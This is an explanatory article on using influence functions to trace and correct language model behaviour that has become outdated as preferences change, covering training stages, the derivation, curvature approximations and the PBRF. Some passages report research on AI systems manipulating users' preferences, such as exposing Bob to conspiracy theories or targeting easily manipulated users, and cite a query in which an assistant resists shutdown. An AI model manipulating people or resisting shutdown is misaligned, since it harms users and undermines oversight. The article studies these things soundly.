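# Influence functions for tracing and correcting language model behaviour when human preferences change

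## What does it mean for a model's training data to go out of date?

Influence functions are a statistical method for estimating how a trained model would change if one of its training examples counted for slightly more or slightly less. Researchers use them on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to work out which training examples led to a particular answer. One proposed use is correcting models when people's preferences change, since a finished model keeps giving answers based on its older training data. If an influence function could identify the examples responsible for an outdated answer, a developer could deal with those examples and leave the rest of the training alone.

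### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its output depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The larger version of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, has 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3 is the running example here because its developers published the data and code for every stage of its training (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

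The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. This product is tiny for a long response, so researchers work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09 and its log-probability is about −2.4. A response the model is certain to give has a log-probability of zero, and less likely responses have lower values.

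Training needs a number for how badly the model is doing, called the loss. For a language model the usual loss on an example is the log-probability of the response with the sign reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y; \theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}; \theta)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is token $t$ of the response, and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. A training step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this many thousands of times. Each example therefore makes tiny changes to billions of parameters that all the other examples also change. The finished model contains no record of which example caused which change, so tracing a behaviour back to its source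 requires a method.

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, which for the larger Olmo 3 was about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other material. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, answers in two sentences.

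Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. It typically uses the same loss, but the data are now prompts paired with answers worth imitating. Then comes preference training, where the data are preference pairs: a prompt with two responses, one of which a judge marked as better. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that every response has a hidden score $r$ and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people choose one over the other:

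$$p(y^{+} \text{ preferred to } y^{-}) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equal scores give a probability of one half. Developers commonly use this formula in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate reward model to produce the scores. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. A response's score is how much more likely it has become than it was under the starting model.

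Many current training recipes add a round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) lists the stages for the chat version of Olmo 3 as SFT, DPO, then this reinforcement learning step. Human taste matters little in this last step. It enters through the SFT answers and the preference pairs, and also through pretraining, because the people who wrote that text had their own attitudes.

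### Three ways for data to fall behind

Preference drift is a change over time in which responses people prefer. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, name several causes: new information, a change in who is giving the judgements, social influence and cultural trends. Standard preference training has no place for any of this. The formula above contains no date, so a judgement from years ago counts as much as one from last week, and where the two conflict, the conflict looks like random error in the labels. Suppose 70 earlier judges chose response A over response B and 30 recent ones chose B. A reward model fitted to all 100 will put the chance that people prefer A at about 70 percent, even if everyone asked today would choose B. (Son and colleagues' own remedy is to give older pairs less weight during training.)

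"Out of date" covers at least three situations, and they call for different treatment.

Training data can go out of date because people reverse the judgements it records. The best measurements of this come from medical ethics. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks, changed their answer to the same pair between 6 and 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. The researchers also trained models on one session's answers and tested them on later sessions. For the least stable participants, the models' errors increased with distance from the training session in three of the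 four tests.

Two weeks is a short time, so these figures are not a reliable measure of the rate of moral change. Some of the reversals surely come from fatigue or inattention, which a model should not learn. Others may be reconsidered judgements that should count. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a record of choices cannot distinguish the two, because it leaves out the reasons. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* that developers usually collect a judgement only once, during the conversation or just after it, so ordinary feedback data lack even a second judgement that could show the first no longer holds.

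**Lapsed standards.** Some responses were acceptable when written but no longer are. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mention *Gone with the Wind*, a film once celebrated and since criticised for its portrayal of race, in *Correcting Large Language Model Behavior via Influence Function*. A training answer that recommends the film warmly without mentioning race might once have drawn no objection. Unlike a reversed judgement, a lapsed standard may leave no label to switch, because an SFT example has only one response and both responses in a preference pair may have the same fault.

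**Missing norms.** People come to expect behaviour that the old data don't cover. Suppose users now want an assistant to ask before it spends their money. Conversations from when chatbots only produced text contain no purchases, so no example teaches the assistant whether to ask. The Olmo 3 developers faced a similar gap in skills when they wanted the model to call outside software, and they created new training data to teach this.

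Tracing can help directly with reversed judgements and lapsed standards, because the training set contains examples of them to find. When a norm is missing, there are no such examples, but an influence function still produces a ranking. If a model makes a purchase without asking, a developer who deletes the hundred highest-ranked examples may well make it worse at shopping, and someone will still have to write examples of asking first.

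### Whether to follow the change

The newer preference is not always the obvious target, as it has been so far. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food, and it is unclear which request it should obey. In a harder version, developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly and perfectly content. The assistant fits her new preferences, but it also caused them to change.

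To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions so that the way a person scores outcomes can change, partly in response to the AI's actions. In their main example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each further exposure scores +100 by the preferences he then acquires. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, its best policy over three or more steps is to expose him to the theories and so change his preferences.

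Keeping to the original preferences is not a safe alternative. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when his preferences were first measured, a system that always serves those preferences will work to keep him one, and will pull him back if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They add that regular updates with new feedback may not end it, since Bob may simply repeat what the system has kept him believing. They compare eight definitions of what it would mean for an AI to serve someone whose preferences change. Each one either allows influence the person might object to, or is so cautious that in many settings the only permitted policy is to do nothing.

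These toy cases use invented numbers, so they show that the failures are possible but not how common they are in real products. The failures depend on AI influencing people's opinions, and there is evidence that it does. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which writing alongside an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, and another in which short AI dialogues weakened people's conspiracy beliefs by 20 percent on average, with effects that lasted at least two months. Many people would welcome the second kind of influence, which makes the problem harder. Training on feedback can make it worse, since models optimised on human feedback learn to target the users most open to manipulation, according to work by Williams and colleagues cited in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026).

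Tomašev and colleagues extend this concern from one person to a population. In their simulation, each user has a set of values, and each assistant keeps a running estimate of them. The estimate always lags behind the user's actual values, and the assistant draws the user towards it. When circumstances change and the pull is strong, users get stuck with values that no longer suit the world around them. This is a mathematical model without data on real people, but it gives a reason not to leave a model's estimate of human preferences fixed, just as Bob's example gives a reason not to update it to whatever the latest feedback contains.

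Anyone who updates a model therefore takes a position on whose preferences count, and when. Son and colleagues openly treat present preferences as the ones that matter. An influence function does not inform that choice, because a person has to make the moral judgement that a behaviour is outdated before tracing it.

### What "without full retraining" can mean

Once someone has made that judgement, two factual questions remain: which training examples produced the behaviour, and whether acting on those examples corrects it. A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the other. Even if the ranking is accurate, deleting the top-ranked examples might achieve little, because thousands of lower-ranked examples produce the same behaviour. Or training on the traced examples might correct the behaviour when a few random examples would have worked equally well, in which case the tracing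 contributed nothing.

This approach is attractive because it might spare a developer from training a model again, but how much it saves depends on which stage of training would otherwise be repeated. Ettinger and colleagues report that the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Pretraining and its follow-on stages took about 47 of those days. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning took the other nine, including trial runs with different settings, evaluation and time lost to unstable hardware.

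In the weakest sense, "without full retraining" means keeping the pretrained model and repeating only the later stages on corrected data, which avoids about five-sixths of the training time. A full set of trial DPO runs for this model took only about 18 hours. But each stage starts from the result of the previous one, so new preference pairs also mean repeating the reinforcement learning that follows, which took about five days. Generating data takes computing time too. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* puts the synthetic data that the developers generated for the later stages of the Olmo 3 family at about 4.9 million processor-hours. The 56 days of training took about 1.4 million, but on a different chip, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

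In a stronger sense, developers also leave the fine-tuning alone and give the finished model a short extra round of training on a small selection of examples. LANCET, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, works this way and is the best-known attempt to apply influence functions to outdated preferences.

The strongest sense involves no further training. The developer uses the gradients to calculate how the parameters would have differed if certain examples had counted for less, then adds that difference to the parameters.

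The cheaper methods may also be less thorough. If a model favours *Gone with the Wind* because its pretraining text includes decades of admiring prose about it, correcting the fine-tuning data leaves that prose in place and can only train the model to answer differently despite it.

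## How does an influence function estimate the effect of one training example?

The direct way to measure what a training example contributed is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models. Statisticians call the difference the leave-one-out effect. Measuring it for documents in Olmo 3's pretraining data would mean repeating the whole training for each one. An influence function uses calculus to estimate this effect from the finished model, without retraining.

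Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of how far a few bad data points can distort a result. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) studied estimators, which are rules that turn data into a number, using essentially their first derivative. A single extreme value can shift an ordinary average by any amount, but it has much less effect on a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values before averaging. Training a model is also a rule that turns data into numbers (the parameters), so the same kind of derivative makes sense there. Statisticians long used it mainly on small problems, such as a 1980 study with 24 data points and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang (2017) cite that study in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, the paper that brought the method into deep learning.

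### Deriving the formula

Suppose 100 people have judged whether a response is acceptable. Eighty said yes, recorded as 1, and twenty said no, recorded as 0. The model is a single number $\theta$, and its loss on a judgement $y$ is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-\theta)^2$. The average loss is lowest when $\theta$ equals the average judgement, so the fitted value is 0.80. How much would this value change if one of the zeros were left out?

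In general, let $J(\theta)$ be the average loss over $N$ training examples and $\theta^*$ the parameters that minimise it. Now give one example, $z$, a small extra weight $\epsilon$ and find the new minimum:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta}\,\big[\,J(\theta) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z;\theta)\,\big]$$

Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the original model. With $\epsilon = -1/N$, the extra term cancels the example's share of the average, which is the same as removing the example. With $\epsilon = +1/N$, the example counts twice. Treating the weight as continuous lets us take a derivative.

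At a minimum the gradient is zero, since otherwise a small step would lower the loss further. So for every value of $\epsilon$:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z;\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Next, differentiate this condition with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon$ to zero. The first term changes because the parameters move, and the second because the weight grows:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla\mathcal{L}(z;\theta^*) = 0$$

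$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the parameter shift gives:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z;\theta^*)$$

In the example, the gradient of the loss on a zero is $\theta - 0 = 0.80$. Every judgement's loss has a second derivative of 1, so their average, the Hessian, is also 1. The fitted value therefore changes at a rate of −0.80 per unit of extra weight on a zero. Removing one zero means $\epsilon = -0.01$, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.0080. Refitting to the other 99 judgements gives 80/99, or 0.8081, a rise of 0.0081.

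The two numbers differ slightly because the formula approximates a curve with a straight line. When a zero gets extra weight $\epsilon$, the fit is exactly $0.8/(1+\epsilon)$. The formula predicts that counting the zero twice would lower the fit by 0.0080, but the actual drop is 0.0079.

The last step is from parameters to behaviour, because nobody can read much from a list of billions of tiny parameter shifts. Choose a query, meaning a prompt and response that stand for the behaviour to be traced, and let $f(\theta)$ be the log-probability that the model gives that response. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) define the query this way in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, which applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The chain rule then gives the influence score:

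$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z;\theta^*)$$

Suppose the fitted value in this example is the probability that the model answers "yes", and the query is "yes". Then $f(\theta) = \log\theta$, whose gradient at 0.80 is 1.25, so the influence score of a zero is 1.25 × (−0.80) = −1.00. The predicted change in log-probability from removing it is +0.0100, and refitting gives +0.0101.

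### What each factor does

The example's gradient, $\nabla\mathcal{L}(z;\theta^*)$, measures how poorly the trained model still fits the example. In the worked example, the gradient for a one is only −0.20 because the model already predicts 0.80, so each one has an influence score of +0.25, a quarter of the size of a zero's. Koh and Liang observe that examples with high loss get more influence, so outliers can dominate a model. If the zeros were recent judgements and the ones were old judgements, each recent judgement would matter four times as much as an old one, but the model's prediction would still be closer to the old judgements because there are more of them.

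The scores also add up to zero, since 80 × 0.25 − 20 × 1.00 = 0. This holds for any model at a true minimum, because the gradients of all the examples add up to zero there. So if any example has a positive score, some other example has a negative one. Some example will rank at the top for every query, so a top rank isn't by itself evidence that an example matters much.

The inverse Hessian accounts for the other training data. In directions where the loss curves steeply, a small parameter shift makes the model much worse on other examples, so the estimated shift is small. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the same gradient moves the parameters a hundred times further in the second direction.

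Leaving out the inverse Hessian can give the wrong answer. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. They calculated the influence of the training images on one test image of a 7. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help and every image of a 1 appeared to hurt. Including it showed that many images of 7s made the model less sure that the test image was a 7. A developer who looks for the source of an outdated answer by searching for similar training examples may therefore get a different list from the one influence scores would give.

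The query's gradient, $\nabla f(\theta^*)$, weights each parameter shift by how much it affects the behaviour. A training example might change the model a good deal and still score close to zero if the parameters it shifts have no effect on the query's response.

### Which way is positive?

Here, a positive score means that giving the example more weight makes the query's response more likely, so removing the example should make the response less likely. Grosse and colleagues use this convention, as do Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*.

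Koh and Liang instead track the query's loss, which goes up when the log-probability goes down. This reverses the sign, so a zero in the example would score +1.00 instead of −1.00. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, also track the loss, but they reduce the example's weight instead of increasing it, so the two reversals cancel out. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) puts a minus sign in front of the derivative of the loss, which has the same effect. If someone tries to weaken a behaviour by deleting the highest-scoring examples under Koh and Liang's sign convention, they will delete the examples that were suppressing it.

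### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that the finished parameters are a true minimum of the training loss and that the Hessian has an inverse, which is guaranteed if the loss curves upwards in every direction. The change in the example's weight must also be small, because a derivative only describes the response close to the starting point.

Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large parameters meets the first two conditions. Koh and Liang trained such a model on 55,000 images of handwritten digits and chose a test image it misclassified. They then removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn and retrained the model each time. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

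They also planted a fault in the training data and tried to trace it. The model used data on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, which left four children, three of them readmitted. The retrained model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one of these errors, each of the four training children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. Inspecting the model's parameters did not reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child. Tracing an error to the training examples that caused it is close to what one would want for outdated preferences, but this case is much easier because the model is simple and very few examples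 caused the fault.

Neural networks break the first two assumptions. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money or to avoid fitting the training data too closely. The gradient is then not zero, so further training would change the parameters even if the data stayed the same. Koh and Liang show that, close to a minimum, this change is approximately the same whichever example one removes, so it shouldn't affect comparisons between examples much. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) regard the extra training as a nuisance in the leave-one-out comparison, and consider influence functions arguably more useful in this respect.

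The Hessian is a bigger problem because it may not be invertible. If we fit the 100 judgements with the sum of two parameters, $a + b$, instead of one, any pair that adds up to 0.80 fits equally well. The loss is therefore flat in the direction that raises $a$ and lowers $b$ by the same amount, and inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by the zero curvature in that direction. Removing a zero judgement changes the best-fitting sum to 0.8081 but still doesn't determine $a$ or $b$.

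In this toy model the ambiguity is harmless, because only the sum affects the prediction. In a large neural network, two sets of parameters that fit the training data equally well can produce different responses to a new prompt. Retraining from a random start may end at a very different set, whereas an influence function describes a small move from the current one. The loss of a neural network can also curve downwards in some directions at the trained parameters. The parameters are then not at a minimum, so the formula no longer describes where a minimum would move. Practical methods avoid both problems by adding a damping term to the Hessian, which also changes what the formula estimates.

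The assumption of a small weight change holds up better, because one example among hundreds of thousands contributes very little to the average training loss. Bae and colleagues found that, for most of the networks they tested, the error from the straight-line approximation was at least ten times smaller than the discrepancies caused by the starting point, unfinished training and damping. Koh and Liang left open whether the assumption also holds when a large group of examples is removed.

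Tests of how much the broken assumptions matter in practice have given mixed results. On a small image network that had not finished training, Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes across the 100 most influential examples. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it from its existing parameters, which is the comparison most favourable to the method. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested the estimates on a range of image and tabular datasets and found them fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Bae and colleagues likewise found that the estimates matched retraining well for logistic regression but poorly for neural networks.

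The leave-one-out effect itself may be part of the problem. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Mlodozeniec and colleagues showing that the effect depends heavily on the randomness of training, so a neural network may have no single correct value to estimate. Some researchers now interpret their scores more narrowly. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, treats a score as the model's response to extra weight on a sentence, not as a prediction of how the model would change if it were retrained without that sentence.

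The derivation assumes a single training loss, but chat models are trained in stages, each with its own loss, and the final parameters need not be a minimum of any earlier stage's loss. Grosse and colleagues calculated influence only for pretrained models and left the combination of pretraining and fine-tuning to future work.

### Choosing the query

The influence formula only works for a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. Whether the model recommends *Gone with the Wind* without mentioning race is a yes-or-no fact, so the log-probability of a sample recommendation is used as a proxy. Even a perfect influence score would therefore measure only the training example's effect on the probability of that particular text.

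The log-probability depends on everything in the sample, so a training example can raise it by helping the model learn the plot of the film, the phrase "timeless classic" or the usual format of a recommendation. None of these is the fault the developer wants to trace.

Grosse and colleagues saw this problem with a query in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training passages all shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. One passage, about Israeli coalition politics, described a government with "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with its human crew to stay. The problem may therefore be less severe in larger models,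 but *Concept Influence* (2026) describes scores based on specific examples as too dependent on the syntax of the prompt.

One way to make the query represent the behaviour more closely is to use many prompts. To trace a model's habit of declining unanswerable questions, Luo and colleagues averaged the log-probability of suitable refusals over 300 prompts. They also averaged over the tokens in each response so that long responses would not dominate. Using many prompts makes the wording of any one matter less, although a phrase that appears in most of the responses will still affect the scores.

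Sindlinger and colleagues contrast two sentences that differ only in the property of interest, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They subtract a training example's influence score for one sentence from its score for the other, so whatever contributes equally to both cancels out. For the film, a developer could write two recommendations that differ only in whether they mention the criticism of its portrayal of race, then look for training examples that push the model towards the version without it. This seems to me the most natural choice for outdated preferences, because a change in preferences is a change in how people compare responses.

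*Concept Influence* estimates a training example's effect on the strength of a pattern inside the model, instead of its effect on the log-probability of a text. The pattern corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This requires first finding a pattern that actually corresponds to the trait.

With any of these choices, the measured quantity can change without changing the model's answers. Removing one zero in the example raised the log-probability of "yes" by 0.01, which makes "yes" about 1 percent more likely. A model that always gives its most probable answer would have said "yes" either way.

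## How are influence scores computed for models with billions of parameters?

The influence formula uses the inverse of the Hessian, which for a language model is too big even to store. A single layer that turns 4,096 inputs into 4,096 outputs has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so this layer alone accounts for about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, which would fill about 560 terabytes at two bytes each. A model with 7 billion parameters has as many weights as about 400 such layers.

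A second difficulty is that each training example needs its own gradient, which has as many numbers as the model has parameters. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) put a single gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 gigabytes. Storing the gradients of 25,000 training examples would take 400 terabytes.

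Multiplying the query's gradient by the inverse Hessian first helps with the first problem. This gives a single list of numbers, and each training example's score is the dot product of that list with the example's gradient. So we don't need the inverse itself, only its product with one gradient per query. Koh and Liang estimated this product with an iterative method called LiSSA, which starts from the query's gradient and refines the estimate using small batches of training data. But an accurate estimate often takes thousands of rounds, according to Grosse and colleagues, and each round takes at least as much computation as a gradient. All those rounds have to be repeated for each new query.

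### Approximating the curvature

Most current methods replace the Hessian with something smaller and better behaved. The first replacement is the Gauss–Newton matrix. A neural network's loss curves for two reasons: the loss is a curved function of the network's outputs, and the outputs are a curved function of the parameters. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps the first kind of curvature and treats the outputs as a straight-line function of the parameters:

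$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[\,J^{\top} H_{\text{out}}\, J\,\big]$$

$J$ contains the rate at which each output changes with each parameter, $H_{\text{out}}$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and the average is over the training data. With the usual language-model loss, $G$ has no negative curvature in any direction, which removes one of the two problems with the Hessian. It can still have zero curvature in some directions, so it may not have an inverse.

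Damping fixes this by adding a small number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, giving $G + \lambda I$. In the earlier two-parameter example, $a + b$, the curvature is 2 in the direction that raises both parameters and 0 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other. With $\lambda = 0.1$, these become 2.1 and 0.1, so the inverse exists. The formula now predicts that removing one zero judgement raises the sum by 0.0076, split equally between $a$ and $b$, compared with 0.0080 without damping.

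Damping has a larger effect in directions with little curvature. Without it, the same gradient moves the parameters a hundred times further where the curvature is 0.1 than where it is 10. With $\lambda = 1$, it moves them only ten times further. The choice of $\lambda$ can therefore change which examples rank highest, and there is no standard value. Grosse and colleagues set it to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer, while *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) treats it as a setting to tune.

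Damping makes the matrix invertible but no smaller. For that, researchers use Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse developed in 2015 to speed up training. It relies on the fact that, for the usual language-model loss, $G$ can be estimated from ordinary gradients. One runs the model on training texts, samples tokens from the model's own predictions, computes the gradients for those tokens, and averages the products of their entries. (Using the real next tokens from the training text gives a different matrix with less favourable properties.)

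In a linear layer these gradients have a simple structure. Each weight connects one input to one output, and its gradient is the value of the input, $a_j$, times the gradient at the output, $s_i$. The curvature between two weights is therefore an average of four numbers multiplied together. K-FAC splits this average in two:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,a_j a_l \, s_i s_k\,] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[\,a_j a_l\,]\;\mathbb{E}[\,s_i s_k\,]$$

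The first factor describes how pairs of inputs vary together, and the second does the same for pairs of output gradients. For the layer above, each factor is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so about 34 million numbers replace 2.8 × 10¹⁴, roughly an eight-million-fold reduction. If $A$ and $S$ are the two factors and $V$ is the query's gradient arranged as a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, then multiplying by the inverse curvature (leaving damping aside) means computing $S^{-1} V A^{-1}$. K-FAC also sets the curvature between weights in different layers to zero, so each layer can be handled separately.

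Splitting the average is exact only if the inputs and the output gradients are independent. Suppose an input and an output gradient each equal 1 on half the tokens and 0 on the rest. The true curvature for the weight between them is 0.5 if both equal 1 on the same tokens and 0 if they never equal 1 together, but K-FAC gives 0.25 in both cases.

Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, repairs part of this error. Any curvature matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and a curvature along each one, its eigenvalue. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along them again, using the full gradients:

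$$G \approx Q \Lambda Q^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda_{ii} = \text{the mean squared gradient along direction } i$$

In the example with one weight, this recovers the correct 0.5 or 0. In a real layer, the measured curvature is right for each direction, but the directions still come from K-FAC and may be wrong. Damping is now easy because we just add $\lambda$ to each eigenvalue. The memory needed is also manageable, since EK-FAC stores three numbers per weight for a 4,096 by 4,096 layer. Fitting it takes a lot of compute, but the same fit can be reused for every later query about the same model.

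The new measurement also helps with long texts. A layer's gradient for a training example is a sum over its tokens, and neighbouring tokens are related. Grosse and colleagues fit the two small matrices as if the tokens were independent, then measure the curvature along each direction from the gradient of the whole sequence.

They restrict the calculation to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. They treat the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, as fixed, and say that this probably misses some influence. Scoring only MLP layers is still common practice. Luo and colleagues do the same, although they fit EK-FAC on the whole SFT dataset instead of a sample.

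Not everyone thinks the eigenvalue correction is worth another pass through the data. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear improvement from it and used plain K-FAC. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) also drops the correction, along with one of the two small matrices for each layer. Its scores only have to distinguish a suspicious batch of prompts from a harmless one, which is easier than ranking individual examples.

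### What the damped formula estimates

All these changes raise the question of what the resulting number means. Bae and colleagues, who found it a poor guide to retraining neural networks, showed that it is a good estimate of something else, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Write $\theta^s$ for the parameters of the finished model, whether or not its training reached a minimum. The PBRF gives the parameters that minimise a new objective:

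$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;+\; \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the predictions on example $i$ have moved from the finished model's. For the usual loss, minimising this term amounts to training on the finished model's predictions instead of the original answers. The second term gives example $z$ its extra weight, as in the original derivation. The third keeps the parameters close to those of the finished model, and the damping constant sets its strength.

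When $\epsilon$ is zero, the finished model is already the minimum, since nothing has moved and both penalties are zero. This deals with the problem of unfinished training. Differentiating as before gives:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z;\theta^s)$$

This is exactly the damped formula, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also points out.

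Suppose training on the 100 judgements stopped early, at 0.78 instead of 0.80. If we remove one zero and continue training to the minimum, the model ends at 0.8081, a rise of 0.0281 that comes mostly from finishing the training. The PBRF without damping goes from 0.78 to 0.7879, a rise of 0.0079, which is the part due to the missing judgement.

Bae and colleagues divide the difference between an influence estimate and true leave-one-out retraining into five parts. The three large ones are the warm-start gap (from the starting point), the proximity gap (from damping) and the non-convergence gap (from unfinished training). These gaps arise because influence functions approximate a different quantity from the result of retraining. The two much smaller parts are errors in calculating that quantity. They are the linearization error, from the straight-line approximation, and the solver error, from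 calculating the inverse only approximately.

To compare the estimates with retraining, researchers removed 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of networks that classify handwritten digits. The table gives the correlation between the predicted change in test loss and the change found by each of three kinds of recalculation.

| Network | Retrained from the original start | Retrained from the finished parameters | PBRF |
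|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals per network, the individual correlations with retraining are noisy, and I wouldn't draw conclusions from the negative ones. But the contrast with the last column is clear. The match with the PBRF is weaker for rankings, which tracing uses, and LeNet's rank correlation was only 0.52. The only language model in the study had two layers. Grosse and colleagues later made the comparison on a language model with 810 million parameters. They found that EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, in a small fraction of the computing time when there were several queries. They did not test how well the PBRF itself reflects what happens in training, and they expect it to miss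 large reorganisations inside a model.

For outdated preferences, an influence score therefore better predicts the effect of adjusting the finished model than the effect of deleting an example and repeating the fine-tuning. Its estimate of the effect of retraining gets worse when many examples are removed at once. In Bae and colleagues' tests, the linearization error rose sharply as the share of removed data grew, and the warm-start gap grew too. A larger damping constant reduces the linearization and solver errors but widens the proximity gap, so the score more accurately estimates a quantity that is further from the effect of retraining.

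### Other families of methods

The alternative that needs the least computation leaves out the curvature and scores an example by the dot product of its gradient with the query's gradient. TracIn, the best-known method of this kind, adds up these products at several points saved during training. These scores don't account for the rest of the training data. In Grosse and colleagues' comparison on the 810-million-parameter model, plain dot products matched the PBRF less well than EK-FAC did, and their top-ranked passages had no noticeable relationship to the query. Many researchers now divide each gradient by its length, which stops a few examples with very large gradients from ranking at the top for every query.

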